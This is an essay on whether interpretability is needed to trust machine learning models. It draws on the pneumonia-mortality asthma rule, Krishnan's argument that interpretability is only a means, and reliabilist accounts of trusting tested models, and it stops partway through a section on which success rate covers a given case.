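# Interpretability as a means to an end: other ways to establish trust in machine learning systems

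## What interpretability is meant to achieve and what trust in a model means

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a machine learning model works or why it gave a particular output. Machine learning fits a program to examples instead of relying on people to write its rules by hand. The fitted program, called a model, takes in a description of a case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns a prediction, such as the chance that the patient will die. Many of the most accurate models are too complicated for anyone to follow, and people often ask for an explanation when a hospital, bank or court plans to act on a model's predictions.

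People usually want a model explained so that they can know it is safe, know it treats applicants fairly, or have grounds for contesting its decisions. Testing the model on new cases and having experts check it can also serve these purposes, and researchers disagree about how far one of these methods can replace another.

Researchers disagree about what interpretability means. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines it as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a human can understand. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) concludes that the term covers several distinct ideas and that anyone who calls a model interpretable should first say in which sense.

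### Training, testing and the black box

A pneumonia study shows the procedure on a small scale. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals. The aim was to predict which patients would die, in the hope that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home, where care is cheaper and more comfortable. Each record held the outcome and 46 findings that clinicians had picked out. A random 70% of the records (9,847 patients) formed the training set, and the other 4,352 formed the test set.

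One of their eight models was a neural network, made of simple units that each multiply their inputs by adjustable weights, add the results and pass the sum through a smooth curve. During training, the software compared the network's output for a patient's findings with what had happened to that patient, then adjusted the weights slightly to bring the two closer. It went through the training set 20,000 times. The finished network had about 600 weights.

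The researchers then validated the models by measuring their performance on data they were not trained on. Among the tenth of test patients that each model rated safest, about 435 people, seven of the eight models were wrong about at most two.

A good score on a test like this is evidence only about patients like those tested, who came from the same hospitals as the training patients, in the same years and under the same care. When the cases a model is used on differ from those in its training or test data, researchers call this distribution shift. To look for problems of this kind, they can use external validation, which tests the model on data from another place or time.

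A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow, because it is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. Cooper and colleagues already applied the term to neural networks, which they found hard to inspect and hard to correct with medical knowledge that the data lacked. Their network had 600 weights, while the language models behind today's chatbots have billions. Beisbart (2026) writes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI systems produce their outputs.

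### Readable models and post hoc explanations

One response is to use a readable model, simple enough for people to inspect directly. The pneumonia project also had one. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) trained a program that produced if-then rules. One rule put patients younger than 23 at low risk if their blood oxygen was above a certain level, and another put anyone with a systolic blood pressure under 60 at high risk. A doctor can read such a rule and disagree with it. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and colleagues (2021) call interpretability crucial wherever the stakes are high.

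A simple form does not guarantee readability, though. Lipton pointed out that a long enough list of rules can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Someone who calls a model transparent may mean that a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or only that mathematicians understand the training procedure. A linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, is transparent in the last sense, but it may not be in the others if it has thousands of inputs or if engineers have heavily processed them.

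The other response is to leave the black box as it is and use a separate method to produce a post hoc explanation of its output. A saliency map, for instance, marks the parts of an image that would most change the output if they changed. Other methods fit a simple model to the black box's behaviour on inputs close to the case being explained, or retrieve the examples that the black box represents as most similar to it.

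Post hoc methods explain a model without changing it, so they don't reduce its accuracy. But their explanations may not be faithful, meaning they may not accurately describe what the model computes. Lipton describes a system in which one model plays a game while a second, trained on explanations from human players, supplies the commentary. The commentary can be plausible and still have little to do with how the first model chose its moves. Saliency maps have a different weakness, since moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Lipton also warns that developers who tune explanations until users are satisfied may unintentionally produce misleading ones.

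### What people want interpretability for

Lipton observed that the usual scores for a model require only its predictions and the right answers, so anyone can compute them for any model, readable or not. If people still want an interpretation, he reasoned, they must care about something the scores leave out. He reviewed the research literature and found five such goals: trust, causal insight, transfer to new settings, information, and fair decisions.

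Besides trust, which needs its own discussion, people hope interpretability will provide causal insight, transfer and information. Scientists want causal insight. Models learn associations, any of which may be due to an unseen third factor, but a researcher who can read them off a model has hypotheses to test. Transfer means that a model keeps working when conditions change, and sometimes the model itself causes the change. For example, borrowers can raise their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits, which improves their debt ratio but doesn't make them more likely to repay. Information matters when the model advises a person who makes the decision. Lipton compares a model that gives only a prediction to an adviser who is asked by a doctoral student where to send a paper and answers only with the name of one conference.

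Lipton's example for fairness is the software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its accuracy gives little assurance that its predictions do not discriminate by race. Proposed European regulations would also have allowed people to contest automated decisions. Lipton argued that, for this to be possible, an explanation must make claims that could turn out to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they do.

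Two of these goals, causal insight and information, are things a reader gets from an explanation. Transfer and fairness are properties of the model, and someone might check for them without explaining anything.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue more generally that the need for explanation arises from incompleteness, because people cannot fully write down what they want and so can neither optimise for it nor test for it. People accept many systems without explanations, such as software that sorts letters by postal code or helps aircraft avoid collisions, either because errors have minor consequences or because long study and use have shown that the system is good enough. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, they say, because it leaves a bias of unknown size, whereas engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it.

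Their examples show that the problem is common. No one can list every situation in which a partly self-driving car might fail. A lender can guard against the kinds of discrimination it has thought of but miss another. A clinical system may be designed to lower cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. Scientific understanding is another example, because nobody can state completely what knowledge is. Goals such as privacy and prediction quality can also conflict, and people may have to balance them case by case.

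If people demand interpretability because the goal is incompletely specified, then specifying more of the goal should reduce that demand. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that fairness and privacy researchers formally defined some of their criteria and then made rapid progress without interpretability. Lipton expected better performance measures to close part of the gap. Maya Krishnan has argued that interpretability matters only as a means to such further ends. However, nobody can write a test for a fault they have not imagined, and an explanation might reveal such a fault. Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations are one way to make gaps in the specification visible.

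Both accounts rest on analysis and on what researchers have written, and neither includes responses from the people who are supposed to want explanations. In a later essay, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), Lipton complained that machine-learning researchers constantly invoke the doctor who refuses an unexplained prediction, but that few of them had bothered to ask doctors what they want.

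### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Researchers who study explanation often cite trust as its purpose but seldom define trust. Lipton noted that if trust is only confidence that a model performs well, then a sufficiently accurate model already warrants it, and interpretability adds nothing.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives a more structured definition, in which a person trusts a model to do some stated thing, called a contract. The person trusts the model if they believe it can keep the contract and they accept being exposed to the consequences if it does not. Trust requires risk, so asking volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust. A contract might be to predict accurately for a certain kind of patient, or not to discriminate by race, and a model can keep one and break the other. Asking whether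 someone trusts a model therefore only makes sense if the question specifies what the model is trusted to do and in what setting.

A model is trustworthy if it can in fact be relied on for the stated task. Trustworthiness is a property of the model, whereas trust is an attitude of the user, and either can exist without the other. People misuse a model when they trust it more than it deserves, and if they trust it too little, they don't use it even where it would help.

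Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose measuring users' trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring again. If trust does not change, something else was causing it. Their example is a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together, since a well-funded developer may build both, but a user who trusts a model because of its interface would keep trusting it if the model got worse. That user's trust may still happen to match the model's quality. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

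Raising trust and making trust well placed are different aims. An explanation that makes users more confident in every model does harm when the model is bad. Jacovi and colleagues therefore say that one purpose of explanation is to increase distrust in models that deserve it.

For someone who decides case by case, the relevant standard is calibrated reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Knowing the system's overall accuracy is not enough for this. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a credit model that is right only half the time, as a coin toss would be. An explanation then shows that it does better on some groups of applicants than on others, so a loan officer can make some use of it even though the model has not changed. A table of accuracy by group would help the officer about as much, so the example better supports the value of knowing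 where a model fails than the value of explanation in particular.

Warranted trust can come from a model's reasoning or from its behaviour, much as a doctor can earn trust by citing respectable studies or by a long history of correct diagnoses. To trust the reasoning, the user must understand how the model really decides and have some idea of what a good decision process looks like. A layperson may lack that idea for an expert task, in which case even a small decision tree does not help. Trust in behaviour depends on the test, whose cases must resemble future cases, whose labels must be correct, and whose score must measure what the user cares about. *Trust in AI* (2022) sides fully with behaviour and holds that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust.

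### The asthma rule

Writers on interpretability still cite a rule that a rule-learning program produced in the pneumonia project. Computer scientist Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, described it in a conference talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017). One night, he said, the program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Even people without medical training could doubt this, and the team asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting.

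The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, so hospitals had probably admitted these patients at once, some straight to intensive care. The patients had probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner and sought help earlier. In the doctors' view, this is why asthmatics died less often than other pneumonia patients. The talk presents this explanation as the doctors' judgement, but *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) states the intensive-care part as fact, without giving a measurement for it.

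A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without the care that had made them low-risk. Testing did not reveal this problem, because the asthmatics in the test set had received the same care.

The team saw the fault only in the readable model. They reasoned that if the rule learner had found the pattern in these records, the neural network surely had too, so they kept the network out of the planned clinical trial. They could have dealt with the asthma problem by retraining the network without the asthmatic patients, but according to Caruana and colleagues, they were worried about other patterns of the same kind, which they had no way to look for. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and also looked safe.

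They chose logistic regression instead, a readable method that adds up weighted findings. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight. Caruana and colleagues report that it performed worse than the network on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived. On one of the project's datasets, the network's AUC was 0.86 and logistic regression's was 0.77. On the other, which had 14,199 patients, the gap was only about 0.02.

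Two decades later Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on those 14,199 patients. It calculates a risk score by adding up values from one graph per finding and ten graphs for pairs of findings, and an expert can inspect or redraw any of them. Its AUC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which is a black box. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and aggressive care explained these two as well, but wanted further investigation before anyone edited the model. Reading the graphs also revealed small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86, but they would need more data to tell whether these were real.

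Researchers already knew about this gap in the 1990s. The database covered only hospital patients, and Cooper and colleagues stated that they had to assume a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. Ambrosino and colleagues listed a similar assumption as a limitation and planned to check it on data that included outpatients. The researchers knew in general terms what could go wrong, and the rule showed a particular group of patients, those with asthma, for whom it would. It is less clear whether the planned check would have found this group without the rule.

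The same model could fail a hospital's requirements and still meet an insurer's. Caruana observed that an insurer estimating future costs would want the asthma pattern left in, because asthmatics who receive the usual care do die less often.

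## The argument that interpretability is only a means

The pneumonia team wanted a readable model so that hospitals would not send home patients who needed urgent care. *Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020) argues that many demands for interpretability likewise serve a further aim, such as ensuring that a decision is justified or does not discriminate, and that interpreting the model is one way to achieve it.

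She argues that "interpretable" and similar words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, and that people can use an algorithm responsibly without interpreting it. These claims are fairly independent, since someone could find a good definition of interpretability and still agree that it is only one of several ways to establish trust.

### An unclear word

People usually call a model interpretable if its users can understand it. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper, Krishnan objects that this definition leaves unclear what it means to understand an algorithm. It also leaves unclear whether people must understand the prediction, the internal process that produced it, or the reasons that justify it. A bank could show a rejected applicant every multiplication its software performed, and the applicant would still not know whether the rejection was reasonable.

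The unclear meaning of interpretability also causes a technical problem. Researchers often propose a measurable stand-in for it, such as a small number of rules. Krishnan argues that nobody can judge whether such a feature captures interpretability without an adequate account of the concept. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving from Mythos to Diagnostics*, describe a similar gap in practice, where researchers tune their methods to narrow technical targets but claim broad, poorly specified benefits such as trust or easier debugging.

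### Causes and justifications

Krishnan argues that a causal account of how an algorithm reached an output does not justify that output, though many people assume that such an account makes the output understandable. In a neural network, an input activates certain pathways, and listing those pathways gives nobody a reason to think the output is right. She compares this to asking a person why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons are firing.

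Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, makes the same distinction using the example of a child who hits her brother. She could say that she raised her right arm and moved it forward very fast, or she could say that he took her favourite stuffed animal. Only the second answer gives a reason that a parent can judge. The published description of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is like the first answer. The program runs many simulated games and then picks the move it visited most often. That description applies to every move the program chooses and doesn't explain what was good about any particular one.

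A reason can also explain a decision without justifying it. Robbins imagines a chess player who makes a move because it makes the board look more balanced, and the move happens to be the best one available. The player's reason explains the move but doesn't show that it is good, so nobody should rely on that player's advice about later moves.

Someone can justify a decision without explaining it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how it was made. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen distinguish motivating reasons, which move an agent to act, from normative reasons, which show that the act is right. They argue that post hoc explanations are presented as giving motivating reasons but give at most normative ones. Babic and Cohen (2024) go further, arguing that current methods often cannot reveal the actual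 reasons for a decision, guide people's planning, or support judgements such as blame.

Krishnan's comparison with neurons works well against descriptions of weights and pathways, but less well against descriptions that mention facts about the patient or the applicant. A causal account may not justify an output, but it can show that the justification is missing. Suppose that software labels someone a dangerous criminal because of their race. The cause of the label is a good reason for a judge to reject it, even if the person does turn out to be dangerous. The asthma rule likewise gave the doctors something specific to object to.

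### Reaching the goals by other routes

Krishnan's two main examples of goals are justification and non-discrimination. She writes in her abstract that pursuing them need not involve anything that looks like an interpretation of the algorithm, but she does not list the alternatives there. *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, by Kim and Doshi-Velez, describes five ways to keep AI systems accountable: openness about data, process and source code; interpretable models; inspection of outputs after the fact; performance tests before and after a product reaches the market; and properties that the design guarantees. Most of these do not require anyone to understand how the model works.

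Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI treats explanation as a means for people to assess whether an automated decision is justified. "Justified" can mean two things here. A doctor may want good grounds for believing a prediction, and a record of accurate predictions for similar patients could provide them. A rejected loan applicant may want the lender to show that the refusal was right on the facts of the case, which a good record does not show. Robbins gives the example of the world's best heart surgeon leaving a sponge inside a patient. Nobody would accept that the surgeon's skill made this the right decision.

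Some checks apply to individual cases. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes an applicant, Anne, who believes that a lender refused her because her salary is too low, but two digits of the salary on her application were swapped. The lender could discover this by comparing the form with a payslip and running the corrected form through the software, without knowing how the software weighs salary. If the form was correct, a loan officer could review the application and give their own reasons for the refusal, but these might differ from the factors that determined the software's decision.

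The clearest support for Krishnan comes from a case that Robbins describes, in which a program that classifies photographs of moles outperforms dermatologists overall but does poorly on dark skin. Robbins points out that the program does not treat skin colour as a reason for calling a mole harmless. Explanations of its individual outputs might therefore look unobjectionable, but measuring its accuracy for each skin tone would expose the problem. Information about the training data could also give a warning, for instance if the data came only from white men.

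Comparing outcomes across groups is less informative when the worry is that a model uses improper reasons. A lender's software may refuse one group more often because its members have lower incomes, or because the software uses their neighbourhood as a stand-in for race, and refusal rates alone don't distinguish the two. A tester could change one input at a time and see whether the decision changes, without looking inside the model.

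However, many researchers would call the result of such a test an explanation. Counterfactual explanations have this form, for example that the bank refused a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. Buchholz counts them as explainable AI even though they describe only inputs and outputs. How strong Krishnan's argument is therefore depends partly on what "interpretability" means, and she finds the term unclear. There are many alternatives to interpretability if it means knowledge of a model's inner workings, but some of them are themselves forms of interpretability if it includes any knowledge of how inputs affect outputs.

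The table divides the two goals that Krishnan names into more specific ones. The routes come from the writers in the last column.

| Goal | Route that needs no account of the inner workings | Where the route comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Justification: grounds for believing outputs | Test performance before and after release | Kim and Doshi-Velez |
| Justification: finding a mistake in one decision | Check the recorded facts and run the corrected case again | Follows from an example in Buchholz |
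| Justification: grounds for contesting a decision | State which change to the input would have changed the output | Counterfactual explanations, which Buchholz discusses |
| Non-discrimination: equal accuracy across groups | Measure accuracy separately for each group | Follows from the mole example in Robbins |
| Non-discrimination: data that represent everyone | Disclose what the training data contained | Robbins; Kim and Doshi-Velez |

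Stating the goal also helps people choose between explanation methods. Building on Krishnan, Buchholz proposes that anyone choosing a method should first specify what they want to explain, to whom, and why. Counterfactual statements can give an applicant grounds to contest a refusal, but they can be poor advice about how to get a loan next time, because they ignore how one change in a person's life causes others. An applicant who changes jobs to earn the extra £15,000 might lose the benefit of a long employment record. Buchholz complains that the European Union's data protection regulation and its draft AI Act imposed transparency requirements without specifying their purpose. His own rule only helps people choose among explanation methods, whereas Krishnan also wants them to consider solutions that involve no explanation.

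Chen and colleagues take up Krishnan's point from inside machine learning. They want researchers to treat interpretability methods as diagnostic tools, like an X-ray or a heart-rate monitor. Each instrument helps a doctor with a well-defined problem, though neither lets the doctor "understand" a patient's health in general. A comparable problem in machine learning is checking whether an image classifier detects one object by relying on another that often appears beside it. On this view, an interpretability method is one candidate among others, and its developers have to show that it helps with a specific task. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote applies similar reasoning to medicine, where opacity is a problem insofar as it may undermine efforts to make sure that a model works beyond the cases it was developed on, or to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together.

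### Which decisions need an explanation

By 2019 Microsoft, Google and the drafters of the European Commission's AI ethics guidelines had each proposed a version of the principle that AI should be explicable. Robbins thinks such a principle is meant to keep people in control, because someone who knows the considerations behind a decision can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it.

Robbins argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on what kind of entity makes it. A parent reasonably demands an explanation when a girl hits her brother but not when she suddenly starts to dance, and it would be strange to require children to be explicable in general. Similarly, a bank doesn't need an explanation when its fraud software locks a credit card until the customer confirms a purchase. A false alarm is annoying, but the customer has the final word, so the software only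 needs to perform better than other methods.

Another example is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Robbins reports that it is 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and recognises cases 30 seconds sooner on average. A rule that all AI must be explicable would prevent its use.

Robbins is too optimistic about the risks in some of these examples. He says the emergency software cannot cause harm, because at worst it misses a case that the operator would have missed anyway. But in a footnote he acknowledges a concern that operators may come to assume there is no heart attack unless the software reports one. He also counts a biopsy as the only consequence of calling a mole malignant, but a malignant mole that the program calls harmless might get no biopsy. An explanation might not prevent either error, so these cases don't refute his main claim,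 but they show that it can be hard to tell which decisions are low-risk, as he concedes.

Robbins would not allow machine learning for decisions that do need an explanation, such as refusing a loan. An explanation is useful only if somebody can tell whether the considerations in it are acceptable. If people already know which considerations are acceptable, he argues, they can write them into an ordinary program with explicit rules and don't need machine learning.

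This argument is too hasty. The pneumonia researchers had a list of 46 findings that seemed relevant, but they still needed data to learn how much each one mattered and how the findings combined. And the doctors could see what was wrong with the asthma rule without writing down every acceptable rule. Robbins accepts that an explanation may point to a consideration nobody had thought of, such as an eye colour that turns out to indicate a disease, but he would then have people test it and add it to the explicit rules.

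Krishnan's and Robbins's arguments therefore lead to different policies on loans. Krishnan's approach allows a black box if other checks can show that its decisions are justified and do not discriminate. Robbins excludes the black box and would replace it with explicit rules, which are a readable model.

### The comparison with human deciders

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people may be asking more of machines than they ask of each other. People often rely on hunches they cannot describe. A loan officer, for instance, may be swayed in the first few seconds by an applicant's grooming. People are also frequently mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards.

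People accept a short statement of reasons from a judge or an official. Zerilli and colleagues argue that explanations of automated decisions should aim for the same level, and that accounts of a system's inner workings are often too long and technical to help. They criticise a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee, which wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in safety-critical fields even if it was less accurate. They say that human experts in those fields cannot provide that kind of transparency either, and that the policy could keep out systems that make better decisions.

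Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out and rejects a blunt version of this argument: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, so the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Zerilli and colleagues take a more cautious position than this one. They support a right to explanation and are inclined to join calls for more transparency, but they doubt that inspecting a system's internals always provides the useful kind of transparency.

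The blunt version is weak because equal opacity could just as well be a reason to demand more openness from both people and machines. Courts and public bodies use appeals, juries and committees to make up for some of the faults of individual judgement, and an automated system may lack these protections. A lender can also apply one faulty model to every applicant, while a prejudiced loan officer sees only some of them. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend the double standard directly and identify two kinds of situations that call for higher standards of transparency. These objections don't apply to the more cautious claim about the level of explanation, which is consistent with Krishnan's remark about neurons.

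### Objections to Krishnan's argument

In a passage that Pedeferri quotes, Krishnan writes that her paper questions both the importance and the coherence of interpretability but "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) try to supply the missing definition. They begin with explanation, which philosophers of science have studied for decades. In one standard form, a general law and some particular facts imply the thing to be explained. For example, a steel ball moves across a table because magnetic fields attract iron-bearing metals and someone has brought a magnet near. If someone replaces the law with many smaller laws that jointly imply it, the explanation becomes harder to understand, but it still implies the conclusion.

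Erasmus and colleagues make the same argument for three other forms of explanation, which rely on statistical laws, causal processes and mechanisms. They conclude that complexity does not make a neural network less explainable, although it does make the explanation harder to understand. They define interpretation as something a person does to an explanation to produce a more understandable one. A full record of a network's calculations would thus already be an explanation, and a simple formula that approximates the network around one case would be an interpretation.

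They find Krishnan's claim that other solutions exist "compelling", and reply only that it is no reason to stop defining interpretability. Their definition is an improvement because it separates having an explanation from being able to follow it. But it relies on one explanation being more understandable than another, and Krishnan complained that nobody had said what "understandable" means for an algorithm. Researchers could answer this complaint for a given audience and task, for instance by measuring whether doctors predict a model's outputs better with one explanation than with another.

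A word can also be useful without an exact definition. "Health" is vague, yet doctors make progress by measuring particular things relevant to it. Because "interpretability" is vague too, it makes sense to ask people which sense they mean, as Lipton did, but vagueness is a weak reason to drop the word.

A more serious difficulty is that interpretation may sometimes be the only practical way to establish trust. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe one such case, in which a system's goals are incompletely specified. The asthma problem, which the usual test missed, looks like another.

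The asthma problem, though, could probably have been found without interpreting a model. A table of death rates for each of the 46 findings would have shown that asthmatics died less often, and a doctor could have questioned this before anyone trained a model. Such a table is practical for a few dozen named findings, but it would not help with the pixels of a photograph, and it could miss a fault that appears only when several findings occur together. Whether interpretation is dispensable therefore depends on the kind of model and the kind of fault, so Krishnan's general argument cannot settle the question.

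Finally, understanding is sometimes part of what people want. Robbins accepts that a chess player or a doctor may value an explanation for what it teaches them, and a scientist who wants to know why a disease progresses needs more than accurate predictions. Some people also think that anyone affected by a decision is owed an explanation. Krishnan's claim is about many of the cases where people complain of a black box, so it allows exceptions like these.

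## The view that a tested record of reliability is enough

Testing can be used more widely than the other alternatives to interpretation because it requires only a model's outputs and the right answers to compare them with. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that a good enough test record is all anyone needs to trust a model.

AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is a good example for people who hold this view. It has predicted the structures of over 200 million proteins, and a large share of the predictions that researchers compared with data were very accurate. Beisbart thinks this record justifies believing the network's next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation. People don't have to follow the network's calculations to be justified in believing it.

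People already trust other devices that have proved reliable. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. According to *Trust in AI*, heart patients often check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker but gradually learn to trust the device.

### Reliabilism

The philosophical basis for this view is reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in a 1979 paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Goldman's central idea is that a belief is justified if the process that caused it usually produces true beliefs. Sight, memory and good reasoning meet this standard, while wishful thinking and guesswork do not. The process must produce true beliefs well over half the time, though Goldman left the exact threshold vague. Someone who sees a tree can be justified in believing it is there without knowing how eyes work,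 and a reliabilist can say the same about someone who believes the output of an accurate model.

Laurence BonJour argued that a belief can come from a reliable process and still be unjustified. In his example, Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One day this power leads him to believe that the President is in New York City, and BonJour thought that Norman was not justified in believing this. If BonJour is right, people also need some reason to think that the process is reliable. Users of a tested model have such a reason, so the objection is much weaker against a tested record than against reliability that nobody has checked.

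The record has to come from an independent check, though. In another well-known case, a driver named Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time she looks, she concludes that the tank is as full as the gauge shows and counts this as another accurate reading. She could never discover a fault this way. Something similar can happen with a medical model if radiologists see its output before they write the reports that are later used as the right answers.

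### Durán's computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted reliabilism to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. They start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person who does not know everything relevant to justifying its results. A computer may produce and discard its steps too fast for anyone to see them, and even someone with a full record may be unable to check every step. For these reasons, Durán and Formanek think that most processes in computational science are permanently opaque to humans. If people had to check every step before believing a result, they could believe very little of what simulations produce.

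Julian Newman argued that opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering and that well-designed software can avoid it. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates some opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one part of a program from people working on another.

They conclude that the grounds for trust must come mainly from outside the calculation, and they name four sources:

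- Verification and validation: checking that a program carries out the intended calculation and that its results match data.
- Robustness analysis: checking whether a result survives changes in the assumptions.
- The history of successful and unsuccessful implementations: whether similar methods have worked before.
- Expert knowledge: what the people who build and use the program know about it and its subject.

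In *Beyond transparency*, Durán extends the account to machine learning. He calls a piece of evidence for reliability a reliability indicator and sorts the indicators into three types. He compares them to the grounds for trusting a microscope, which include the laws of optics used to build it, the observer's skill, and a scientific community able to accept or reject the observer's reports.

| Type of indicator | What it covers | Examples |
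|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | How well developers built the program and how well it performs | Low error rates, tests on unusual data, careful handling of data |
| Scientific practice | How far the program draws on established knowledge | Experts' choice of data and settings, accepted theories and causal relationships built into the program |
| Social assessment | Whether the relevant community accepts the outputs after scrutiny | Debate, replication, further experiments |

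Durán requires more than accuracy because of cases like one from 2016, when Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 photographs, of which about 1,120 showed people with no convictions. The network's AUC was 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that it classified about 95% of faces correctly, but AUC measures how well a classifier ranks members of one class above members of the other. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs in the original test.

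Durán argues that this network's output does not justify believing that a person is a criminal, however accurate the network is. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to any established knowledge about them.

This case does not clearly show that accuracy is insufficient. Wu and Zhang tested their network on one collection of photographs, with labels for who had been convicted or was wanted by the police, not who had committed a crime. A reliabilist could say that the network was never shown to be accurate at the task its makers claimed it could do. Knowledge of criminology would still be useful, because it would give people reason to doubt the score and help them decide what else to test.

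The social indicators are clearest in Durán's account of baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Researchers identified the drug as a possible treatment for COVID-19 using BenevolentAI, which searches medical papers and drug data. Other scientists warned that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against viruses, especially in patients with poor immunity. The original team largely accepted this concern, and further laboratory tests supported their belief in the drug. But much of the justification came from evidence about baricitinib rather than from the reliability of the system used to find it.

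Computational reliabilism has two further problems. Durán admits that he has not settled how to weigh the indicators or resolve conflicts between them, so a hospital cannot use the theory to decide what to do if a model passes its tests but the hospital's specialists doubt it. Reliability and transparency are also less distinct than he suggests. He first describes BenevolentAI's graph of relationships among diseases, genes and drugs as a way to make the system transparent, and later counts it as an indicator of reliability.

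### The comparison with medical treatments

Critics of black boxes in medicine often say that doctors must be able to justify their recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) discusses an older account of justification, in which an expert, or a computer system that stands in for one, should be able to show how a decision rests on knowledge of causes and on the principles of the field.

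London replies that doctors often cannot do this either. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have treated mood disorders with lithium for decades, though it is still uncertain why it works. He argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and confirm it by observation. He would limit each machine learning system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate.

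The comparison with drugs supports a stricter test than many models receive. A randomised trial measures the effect of using a drug by comparing patients who received it with similar patients who did not. Scoring a model on stored records does not measure the effect of using it, which is how the pneumonia network could score well and still be dangerous for asthmatics. A trial in which the network decided whom to admit might have revealed the danger, but only by sending some asthmatics home. This is a good reason to look for such faults before a trial, for example by reading the model.

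In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam make a different argument for testing. They think current explanation methods are unlikely to help doctors judge individual predictions. For example, a heat map may highlight part of a chest X-ray that a model has classified as pneumonia, but the doctor still can't tell whether the model responded to cloudiness in the lung, the outline of the heart, or a texture that the X-ray machine produced. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous validation, including external validation, and warn against requiring explanations for clinical use. Their criticism applies to post hoc explanations, not to readable models like the one that exposed the asthma problem.

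Others defend explanations in medicine. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can improve users' working understanding of a black box and help clinicians justify their decisions. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) points out that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems. This practical point about which systems doctors will use does not show that their preference is correct. After reviewing both sides, Blackman finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

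In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Karin Jongsma argued that an algorithm's reliability can justify a doctor in believing its result, but that the doctor still has to consider whether acting on it is right for the patient.

### Which cases a success rate covers

Suppose a model predicts that an 80-year-old woman with asthma will survive pneumonia. It may have one success rate for all patients, another for women, another for people over 75, and another for asthmatics. A reliabilist needs to know which of these rates determines whether the prediction is justified.

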